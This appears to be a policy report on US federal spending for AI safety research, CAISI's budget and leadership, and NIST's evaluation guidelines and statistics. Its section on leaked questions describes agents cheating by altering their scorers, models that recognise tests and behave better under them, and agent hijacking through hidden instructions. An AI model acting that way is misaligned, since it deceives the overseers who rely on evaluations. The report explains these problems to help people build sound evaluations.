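Each project can receive up to $2 million over two years. The first phase lasts 15 months and covers theory, experiments and comparison with the best existing systems. An optional nine-month second phase extends the work to more kinds of AI. Some teams develop the new methods and must release open-source software, while others build a shared library so that the methods work together. DARPA pays as teams reach milestones, which include taking part in competitive hackathons. The hackathons are for CLARA's own teams, so they don't fulfill the White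 House's directive. Proposals were due on April 17, 2026, and DARPA planned to complete the awards within 120 days of announcing the program.

CLARA's approach is promising for planning tools and supply chains, where people can write down most of the rules. It is less useful for explaining why a frontier model gave a strange answer, because such models are not built from rules. A reasoning program could check some of a model's answers, but it would not make the model itself easier to understand.

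DARPA has worked on interpretability and robustness since at least 2017, when its Explainable AI program began. Its Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program, announced in 2022, combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Under SABER, a program from 2025, researchers attack AI systems meant for the battlefield to find their weaknesses.

The Department of Energy's most visible effort is the Genesis Mission. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for using AI, and only part of it, if any, will go to understanding or securing AI systems. The department's Office of Science also funds AI research with national security uses, some of it classified, so outsiders cannot see everything it spends on robustness.

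### The National Science Foundation's budget

NSF funds most of the federally supported academic research on AI safety, often through ordinary computer science grants. In 2023 it also started a dedicated program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy. The program's first round of awards totaled $10.9 million. Since then NSF's whole budget has been in dispute.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress |
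|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $3.9 billion | About $8.75 billion enacted |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic ship | Not settled; the House backed a 20% cut, the Senate draft a modest increase |

Congress gave NSF more than twice what the White House requested for 2026. Widder (2026), a career advocate for the agency, argued in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that this is part of a pattern in which NSF has lost its standing in the executive branch but the appropriations committees have kept defending it. The 2027 positions are from McKenzie (2026), *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Fiscal year 2027 began in October, and a stopgap law funds the agency until December 11.

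The White House spared AI from the worst of its proposed cuts. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $655 million for AI, about a sixth of the discretionary total, and lists it as one of two "Frontier Initiatives" with the highest strategic importance. The overview's paragraph on AI cites the Action Plan and covers basic and applied research, education, data, computing and testbeds, but it does not mention interpretability, control or robustness.

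Protecting the AI budget would not fully protect AI safety researchers, who also depend on general grants, student fellowships, and colleagues in mathematics and cognitive science. In fiscal year 2025, NSF funded about 20% of the proposals it evaluated from colleges and universities (7,506 of 38,047). The 2027 request is about 55% below the 2026 appropriation. If the number of proposals and the average award stayed the same, a cut of that size would lower the success rate to roughly 9%, and the House's 20% cut would lower it to about 16%. The real rates could be lower, because NSF must keep paying for grants it has already made.

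An appropriation also does not guarantee that the money reaches researchers. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that, over the past year, NSF held back $1.4 billion Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget. The House proposed a cut of about the same proportion for 2027.

NSF has also moved money within its research account. The account is $7,176.5 million in 2026, the same as in 2024, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that the six traditional research directorates lost 16% over those two years. Part of the money went to a newer directorate for technology and partnerships, which by law must spend a large share of its budget on small businesses. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell further. One of them is computer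 science, so the part of NSF closest to AI safety has lost more than 5% of its budget before inflation, while AI was supposed to be a top priority.

NSF's spending on infrastructure is more encouraging for the field. The agency has put $75 million, and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million, into an Allen Institute for AI project to build fully open models for science. Interpretability researchers will be able to study the internals of these models. NSF also leads a program that gives academics computing time and data. The program has supported more than 600 research teams, according to the Wilson Center.

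When the plan came out, *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Stephenson, Langevin et al., 2025) welcomed its attention to interpretability but warned that it would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines". That warning was fair for academic research. Congress has prevented the deepest cuts, but in December 2026, professors deciding whether to take on doctoral students still don't know how much NSF will have to spend this year.

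### How much does the government spend?

No agency publishes a total for interpretability, control and robustness research. NSF's $655 million is a broad budget line that also pays for teaching and equipment. Agencies use different terms for similar work, such as "explainability", "assurance" and "trustworthy AI", and both agencies and grant applicants change their terms when priorities change. Some defense work is classified. Anyone adding up the figures could also count AI Forge money twice, because DARPA and NSF run it together, or mistake announced ceilings for actual spending.

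A rough estimate is still possible for the programs described so far, but it requires guessing how many projects CLARA funds and what share of NSF's AI money goes to these subjects.

| Source | Low assumption | Per year | High assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | 5 awards of $1.5 million | $7.5 million | 10 awards of $1.5 million | $15 million |
| CLARA | 5 projects at $1 million a year | $5 million | 15 projects at $1 million a year | $15 million |
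| NSF's AI line | 1% of $655 million | $6.6 million | 5% of $655 million | $32.8 million |
| Total | | $19.1 million | | $62.8 million |

The visible spending is probably tens of millions of dollars a year. This estimate depends most on the NSF share, for which there is little evidence. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants equaled 1.7% of the current AI budget line, but those grants ran for several years, and NSF funds related work elsewhere. The estimate excludes classified research, DARPA's other programs, the Energy Department's laboratories and CAISI, and it assumes that AI Forge makes its awards. Even at the high figure, ten years of this spending would total about an eighth of the $5 billion pledged for AI in science.

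Someone could improve the NSF figure by reading the grant summaries in the agency's public database, but they would have to decide which grants count. For example, many "robustness" grants are about cameras that fail in fog, while the White House asked for robustness against attackers.

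## The budget, staff and legal standing of CAISI

The White House named CAISI in twelve of the twenty directives, so a large part of the plan depends on whether this small center has the money and staff to do the work. CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November.

### Two changes of name

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Its staff tested new models by agreement with the developers and wrote guidance on AI risks. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later.

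On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure. Some advocates of AI regulation were relieved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson added that lawmakers now had to give the center enough resources and authority.

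The second change followed from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". On September 29, 2026, he signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order, number 14434, applies to official communications and documents other than statutes (Mills, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Trump argued that day that "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In early December he was still calling the new term "much more accurate", though some agencies had kept using the old one (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

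NIST began complying the day after the order, when it edited its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence*. By October 12, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also puts innovation ahead of standards, which Trump's remarks about vocabulary do not explain.

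The center's mission hardly changed. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The center still makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and innovation policy, printed the opening of the June 2025 list. Apart from the new term, the main difference in that part is that the current page has the center helping industry with standards alongside "NIST staff", while the June text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

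The new vocabulary could still cause legal trouble. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explained that existing legal definitions of AI stand for now. But Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence for federal statutes, a period that ended on November 28. Developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. If Congress adopted a definition like that, a law about "SI" could miss a model that is very good at designing viruses but ordinary at everything else. CAISI's present mission avoids this problem because it refers to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

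### What $10 million pays for

Congress first set aside up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024, before the plan existed. The amount is no higher now and buys less after inflation. Like NSF, NIST began fiscal year 2027 under the stopgap law, which generally keeps agencies at their previous funding level and stops them from starting new programs.

Divided evenly among the twelve directives, $10 million comes to about $830,000 each. Divided among the sixteen tasks Curl counts across the whole plan, it comes to $625,000 each. An even division is unrealistic, because joining a meeting about another agency's program costs very little, testing a frontier model costs a great deal, and some of CAISI's work has nothing to do with the plan. But the averages give an idea of the scale, since one share would pay for three or four technical employees.

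Longterm Wiki's entry *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six teams as of April 2026: agent security, applied systems, chemical and biological risks, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The wiki's fact check could not confirm the list, although NIST's publications mention an applied systems team. If the six teams exist and an employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office overhead, the budget allows roughly the following.

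| Share spent on computing, contractors and travel | Left for staff | Employees | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 40 | 6.7 |
| 20% | $8 million | 32 | 5.3 |
| 40% | $6 million | 24 | 4 |

The table's figures are not headcounts, because CAISI can borrow people from other agencies or from the rest of NIST, whose payroll may cover some of them. But the table suggests that a team might have four to seven people, including some managers. At that size, two resignations could remove most of what the government's civilian testers know about a subject such as AI and virology.

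Computing is the budget item most likely to grow. Suppose a cybersecurity evaluation has 200 tasks, and testers run each one ten times because an AI agent that fails once may succeed on another try. If each run uses $50 of model time, evaluating one model costs $100,000 (200 × 10 × $50). At ten models a year, this test alone would use a tenth of CAISI's budget. Developers often give testers free access, which removes most of this cost for American models but leaves CAISI dependent on the companies it is testing. CAISI can run open-weight models on its own or rented machines. Harder tasks take longer, and a run in which an agent spends two days trying to break into a simulated network could easily cost more than $50.

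CAISI was also slow to recover from its first months under the new administration. In February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss close to 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. The institute had many of them because it was barely a year old. NIST dismissed about 70 people across the whole agency in March, but the threat gave researchers with other offers a good reason to leave. ABC News reported further departures in 2026.

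### The British comparison

ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. This implies around $80 million for the institute, which is consistent with the £66 million a year it reported in 2025. The institute also reported having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test than the United States.

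The gap in testing capacity is probably smaller than eight to one. The UK institute funds outside research as well as its own, including through a grant fund for work on alignment. The US government also pays for AI testing outside CAISI, at the national laboratories and in the intelligence agencies, and some of that spending is classified. Even so, the two institutes do similar work, and a US official who wants a second opinion on an American model may find the larger team in London. The institutes sometimes work together, and NIST lists joint work from both before and after the June 2025 renaming.

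The difference comes from funding and hiring rather than law. British ministers gave the UK institute more money and, from the start, made a point of hiring senior people from the leading companies. As of 2025 the institute was part of a government department, could not make companies submit their models and, like CAISI, relied on agreements with developers.

### Recruiting leading researchers

The directive on recruiting leading AI researchers listed NIST and CAISI first among the agencies that needed them. No agency was in charge, so it is hard to say who should have reported on progress.

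The closest government-wide effort is the US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025. It aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The program could help agencies build software, but it is not designed to attract the few hundred people in the world who have trained or seriously tested frontier models.

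Pay makes it harder for CAISI to hire experienced researchers, but it can't be the whole explanation for the center's hiring difficulties. The usual ceiling on federal salaries was about $195,000 in 2025, and leading companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often in shares that a government tester would have to sell to avoid a conflict of interest. However, the UK institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to around £145,000, which is close to the American ceiling. British recruits took a large pay cut for interesting work, early access to unreleased models and colleagues they respected. CAISI can also offer interesting work and early access, but it is harder to keep respected colleagues while the center's budget and leadership are uncertain.

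Security clearances also make hiring harder. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so some of its staff may not need a clearance, but anyone who compares results with the intelligence agencies does. Approval can take many months, and a researcher with a job offer from a company may not wait. Clearances are generally limited to citizens, and a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States were born abroad. The UK has the same problem with its own citizenship rules for sensitive posts, and it has a much smaller domestic pool of researchers.

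In April 2026, Collin Burns became CAISI's director. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was known for studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Few people fit the directive better, but Burns lost the job in less than a week. According to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian news article that relies on the *Washington Post*, officials forced Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute.

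If the account is right, the worry behind this was reasonable, because a director from one developer would be judging that developer's models and its competitors', and the competitors could suspect favoritism. Governments normally deal with such conflicts by making officials sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions. If a past job at a leading company disqualifies someone, the government has ruled out much of the group it said it wanted to recruit. Other candidates will also have noticed that a person could leave a well-paid job for CAISI and lose the new one within days.

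### A center without a permanent director

Chris Fall took over the same month. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had then been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, so an experienced science administrator had replaced an AI researcher. Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department gave no other reason.

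Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but Raman was still acting director in early November. By then he had held the post longer than Fall had.

An acting head can keep tests running, and the center has continued to issue draft guidance under its new name. But an acting head with another full-time job will find it harder to ask Congress for more money or to tell a company that its model needs another month of testing. Hiring also suffers, because senior researchers want to know who they will work for.

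Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger role. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would have been around when Burns and Fall were appointed. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

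Some people think being close to the president will help the center, because it may get more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass an AI company, or play up findings about a company the president dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that such institutions should be run by nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

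What happened to Burns gives the critics' worry more weight. The worry would carry less weight if CAISI routinely published its methods and results, because outsiders could then see whether the White House had changed a finding. But ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

### No law of its own

The White House could rearrange CAISI this easily because Congress never passed a law creating it. The center operates under NIST's general authority over measurement, technical standards and research. A 2020 law on AI research also required NIST to develop voluntary standards and a framework for managing AI risks. Those laws let CAISI test a model if its developer agrees, but they don't require developers to hand over models or allow CAISI to delay a release or fine anyone.

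A new administration can usually reshape an office that an earlier one set up inside an agency. In 2025, Lutnick renamed the center and changed its priorities by announcement. The annual spending law normally requires the department to tell the appropriations committees 15 days before it reorganizes or renames an office, but the department doesn't need their consent. Congress can give the center some protection, a year at a time, by setting money aside for it by name. A secretary could probably close the center by waiting for the next budget or by moving its staff elsewhere in NIST.

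CAISI therefore works through agreements. For example, it has signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. This is a standard contract under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how to a joint project, but no money. Such agreements can protect a company's secrets and settle in advance who owns the results, though either side can decline to sign another.

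CAISI has a little more leverage where the government is a customer. It has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to support evaluations of AI models offered to federal agencies. A company that refuses testing can lose a sale, which may persuade those that want federal contracts but will do little about models sold only to the public.

The Commerce Department can compel companies to act, but only through powers held outside CAISI. In June 2026 its use of export controls effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, as Сизов recounted. It lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. Export controls are poorly suited to regulating model safety because they exist to keep technology from foreign buyers and set no standard for how safe a model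 must be before Americans can use it. They also leave the decision to the secretary, who may or may not ask CAISI for its test results.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have tried to give the center a firmer legal basis. In 2024, Senate and House committees approved separate bills to establish a body like the AI Safety Institute in law, but neither was enacted before that Congress ended. The bills emphasized voluntary standards and would not have let the institute compel anyone, so their main practical benefit would have been to make its existence more secure.

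In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation program before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would place the program in the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, cleared scientists and long experience with nuclear weapons. If Congress chose that model, CAISI could be left writing standards while the Department of Energy ran the mandatory tests.

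Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

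A power to go to court would still be more than CAISI has now, but government lawyers might have good evidence of a dangerous capability and still lose because of the word "imminent". An evaluation can show that a model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous virus, or that it can break into a certain kind of network, but it usually can't show that somebody is about to use the model that way. A judge would also look closely at how many times the testers ran the experiment and whether they had tried to disprove the result, so a court-based system would need a better-staffed testing center than a voluntary one does.

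The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these proposals that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Who should lead

The argument for a larger CAISI is partly that its tasks have outgrown its budget and partly that companies prefer to deal with it. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies have selfish reasons to want this, because one federal tester is easier to deal with than fifty states, especially if that tester is a technical agency with no power to punish. But a developer that trusts the testers will also show them more, including unreleased models and its own doubts about those models.

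The Federation of American Scientists would go further and build a national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department alongside a stronger CAISI. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues for this largely on the grounds of exports and American leadership in standards, which is sensible politics with this administration. It may also be risky for safety testing, because a laboratory that Congress funds to promote American AI will find it awkward to publish poor test results for American models.

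Others would rather have the intelligence agencies in charge, and events have moved somewhat in their direction. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed in June, uses a classified threshold to decide which models have worrying cyber capabilities, so staff without clearances can't apply it. The National Security Agency also knows which software flaws foreign hackers already have, so it can tell whether a model has found a new flaw or a known one. It has computing power and cleared specialists that CAISI could not buy with ten times its budget.

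But intelligence agencies also use software flaws to spy. If a model found a serious flaw in a widely used product, the agency might want to keep it secret for a while, even though the public would be safer if the manufacturer were told immediately. The government has a formal process for weighing those interests, but the deliberations are private. Foreign customers would trust an assessment from a spy agency less, and many researchers would not want to work on tests they could never discuss. Secrecy also makes it difficult for outsiders to improve evaluation methods by finding mistakes in them.

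Dividing the work between CAISI and the intelligence agencies seems better than giving it all to one of them. CAISI could deal with the companies, run the unclassified tests and publish the methods, while the intelligence agencies and national laboratories ran the tests that require classified information. CAISI's mission page already describes roughly this arrangement. For it to work, CAISI would need enough experts with security clearances to question the classified results, and a director with the standing to disagree with an intelligence chief who is also the president's AI czar.

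## Evaluation guidelines, measurement science and testbeds

CAISI's $10 million a year must also fund work for people who will never test a frontier model. For example, an office choosing software to read benefit claims needs to know whether a particular product reads them well enough. The White House grouped five directives on such questions under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". By December 2026, NIST had issued draft guidelines, opened a small testing platform and relaunched a consortium, and NSF had funded testbeds. There is much less evidence that agencies use the results when they buy AI.

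### Guidelines for benchmark tests

The White House wanted NIST to publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI "for their distinct missions and operations and for compliance with existing law", according to AGORA's copy of the plan. NIST's main response is AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that CAISI released on January 30, 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score, such as exam questions with an answer key.

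NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. That includes staff at agencies, but CAISI did not tailor the draft to any agency's mission or legal duties. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the draft as its response to the directive on agencies, but on the same slide it described the goal as guidelines "for frontier developers". CAISI took comments until March 31, and NIST's list of the center's announcements up to late November includes no final version. A second NIST draft, from August, may suit agencies better because an organization can use its four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, to build an assessment around its own objectives.

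AI 800-2 divides an evaluation into three stages. Suppose, for example, an agency that pays disability benefits wants a language model to find the date of injury in claimants' letters.

The agency first writes down which ability it is testing and how it will use the result. CAISI wants evaluators to specify both, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). Here the ability is finding a date in an untidy letter, and the agency will use the result to choose a product. It then selects a benchmark and records whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only a proxy. A public reading test would be a proxy, while a set of four hundred old letters whose dates clerks have confirmed would measure the ability directly. Automated scoring works here because each letter has one right answer that won't change, but it would work badly for judging whether a model's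 reply to a bereaved claimant was tactful.

In the second stage, the agency designs and runs the test. It chooses the prompt's wording, the number of attempts per letter, how long the model may reason and whether it can use the internet. CAISI's principles for these choices include making results comparable between models, resembling real use, controlling costs and getting good performance out of each model. These principles can conflict. If one product does better with ten times as much reasoning, a test that allows this will favor that product, but the agency may be unable to afford that much reasoning for a million letters a year. Staff also have to look for bugs, such as a scoring program that accepts only "March 3" and marks the equally correct "3 March" wrong.

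The third stage is analysis and reporting. CAISI recommends giving a margin of error, sharing test details and limiting conclusions to what the test measured. The agency could report that a model found the date in 80% of typed English letters from 2025, but not that the model is ready to process claims.

Outside reviewers mostly liked the draft. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups commended CAISI for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, was already referring evaluators to the draft for the extra problems that arise when testing AI agents.

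### How many questions are enough

Suppose one model finds the date in 80 of 100 letters and another in 85. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04 for the first model. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 percentage points. The first model's accuracy on letters of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so the agency cannot tell whether the two models differ in accuracy. Halving the margin to about 4 points takes four times as many letters, or 400, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

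Even 400 letters are slightly too few if each model gets a different set. Both scores are uncertain, so the margin of error for their difference is larger than for either score alone.

| Letters per model | Margin for the 80% score | Margin for the 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |

Comparing the models takes fewer letters if both are given the same ones and the results are compared letter by letter. Suppose that out of 400 letters, both models find the date in 310, only the first does in 10, only the second does in 30, and neither does in 50. The scores are still 80% and 85%, but the models differ on only 40 letters, and the second is right on three quarters of those. The margin of error for the difference drops to about 3 points, which is small enough to conclude that the second model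 is better at this task.

An average can also hide a legal problem. Suppose 80 of the 400 letters come from people who learned English as adults, and the first model finds the date in 51 of those and in 269 of the other 320. It scores 80% overall but only 64% for the smaller group, with a margin of error of more than 10 points. An agency that has to treat claimants equally would want to test many more letters from that group before buying the product. The White House raised this kind of question when it mentioned "compliance with existing law", and a general guide to benchmarks does not settle it.

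### What the score refers to

In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation. The report contributes to the directive on the science of measuring AI, which NIST leads with the Energy Department and NSF. Kratsios had said at an event on the plan that how to measure and evaluate models "is still an open scientific question", the American Institute of Physics reported.

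NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. If a model always gets the same 80 letters right and the same 20 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. The agency needs to know the generalized accuracy because it will be receiving new letters, and for those the margin of 8 points still applies. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a vendor could correctly report a lead that gives the buyer very little information.

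Running the test several times makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. If B is the variance between questions, W the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and k the number of runs, the standard error for n questions is √((B + W/k)/n). If B and W are both 0.08 and the test has 100 questions, ten runs reduce the 95% margin of error from 7.8 percentage points to 5.8. No number of runs can bring it below 5.5, so reducing it further requires more questions.

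NIST also tested generalized linear mixed models, a method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. Roughly, the method treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the systems' answers together. Applied to 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, it gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, although it needs more assumptions. On one benchmark, of difficult science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how difficult each question was for the models. An agency should therefore be careful about assuming that a model will handle the cases its own staff consider easy.

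In another benchmark, the models averaged roughly 83% on both simple table tasks and logical argument tasks, but they were less consistent from run to run on individual logic questions. Consistency matters in an office. If a model always fails on handwritten letters, the agency can send those to a clerk, but if it fails on different letters each time, a clerk has to check all of them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks CAISI to give reliability as much weight as accuracy. Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, measuring whether each model behaved consistently, handled changes in wording, could predict when it was likely to fail, and avoided serious harm when it did. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved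 only marginally. Those models are all now at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

The researchers asked CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft instead treats the number of runs as a setting to balance against cost. For the letters, the researchers are probably right. Five runs with each of four prompt wordings would produce 8,000 answers (400 × 5 × 4) and cost $80 at one cent each. For an agent that works for hours on each task and costs $20 a run, the same design would cost $160,000, and a small agency would have good reason to do less.

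The Princeton comment also warns that wrong answer keys in a customer service benchmark made models look overconfident when they had solved the task correctly. After the researchers removed the known errors, nearly all of the models' scores for predicting their own failures improved. The researchers strongly supported CAISI's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, the full records of what a model did. They had found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in that benchmark, which a final score would not have revealed.

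### Leaked questions and models that recognize tests

Adding questions to a test does not correct a score that is inflated because the model has already seen some of the answers. Suppose a model would get 75% on new questions, but 20 of the 100 questions in a public test were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It would score 80% (0.75 × 80 + 20 = 80 correct answers). If the same share of a 400-question test had leaked, it would also score 80%. The margin of error would be half as large, but the estimate would still be 5 points too high.

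Internet access during a test can cause the same problem, because a model may look up the answers. Cutting off access prevents this but makes the test less realistic for an agent that will work online. Smith reported that CAISI considers this choice particularly consequential. Agents can also cheat without the internet, for example by changing the program that scores them. CAISI has published research on such behavior.

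A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Such suspicion hardly affects a test of reading dates, but it can distort a test of how an agent will behave. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 5% of claims when it thinks they are real and 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of the trial cases, the testers will measure an error rate of 2.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%), about half the true rate.

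More realistic tests should reduce this error. To study agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of plausible files. But a more capable model may notice smaller flaws in the imitation, so evaluators also need to check how systems behave once people are using them. CAISI's AI 800-4 collects current practices and difficulties in this kind of monitoring.

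### Testing on hidden data

In July 2026, NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform run by its Information Technology Laboratory that grades models on data developers have not seen. Its road map describes two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). Someone with an unpublished dataset can offer it along with a task and learn how leading models perform. A developer can submit a model and learn how it performs on the available tasks and compares with other models. NIST keeps the test data private, which should prevent the leaks described above. It plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

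The platform's three opening tasks test how well models analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, although Defense One (2026) described it as focused on AI safety. The platform began with results from a single model. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, including some with sensitive but unclassified government data. The road map has four phases but no dates, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part. In the first phase, NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of additional tests and models.

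Developers can still game a test when its data is hidden. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a test with 100 questions, the best version will score about 87% by luck, assuming their errors are independent. A developer that advertises only that score will overstate the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Limiting submissions and giving the top-scoring models a second hidden test would both reduce the problem.

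NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. For now, an agency that handles claims can learn little from a model's score on images of quantum dots. The platform would be more useful if the agency contributed its own letters, which NIST promises to protect as controlled information.

NIST has other measurement projects. CAISI built an automated system that searches for attacks on AI agents by trying variations and developing the most successful ones. It also measures how much effort a successful attack takes. ARIA, a program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, produced a pilot evaluation that combined different kinds of data into one measure. NIST said in its report on the pilot that it still planned to formalize the mathematics behind this measure and work out how to carry uncertainty through it. Until then, a small difference in the measure is probably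 not a good reason to choose one product over another.

### Measuring uplift

Even a good benchmark leaves out the person using the model. A model may know a lot about chemistry but be little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. It can be harmful, such as helping someone make a weapon, or useful, such as helping a clerk finish more claims. NIST is also interested in useful uplift. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined covers research on evaluations that keep private data secure, which NIST said could help people measure things like workforce and productivity uplift.

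CAISI released draft evaluation guidelines, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the comment period runs until February 22, 2027, so agencies will not have a final version before then.

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, as in medicine. Researchers recruit people with similar training and randomly assign them to work with or without the AI system. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time, and usually the same access to ordinary tools such as a search engine. Judges then grade the work without knowing which group each person was in. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated.

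Suppose 40 people work in each group, and 24 succeed with the system and 14 without it. The uplift is 60% − 35% = 25 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40), or about 0.11, which gives a margin of 21 points. The system probably helps, but the true uplift could be anywhere from 4 to 46 points. An official deciding whether a model is dangerous, or worth its price, would want a narrower range. Halving the margin would take 320 people instead of 80.

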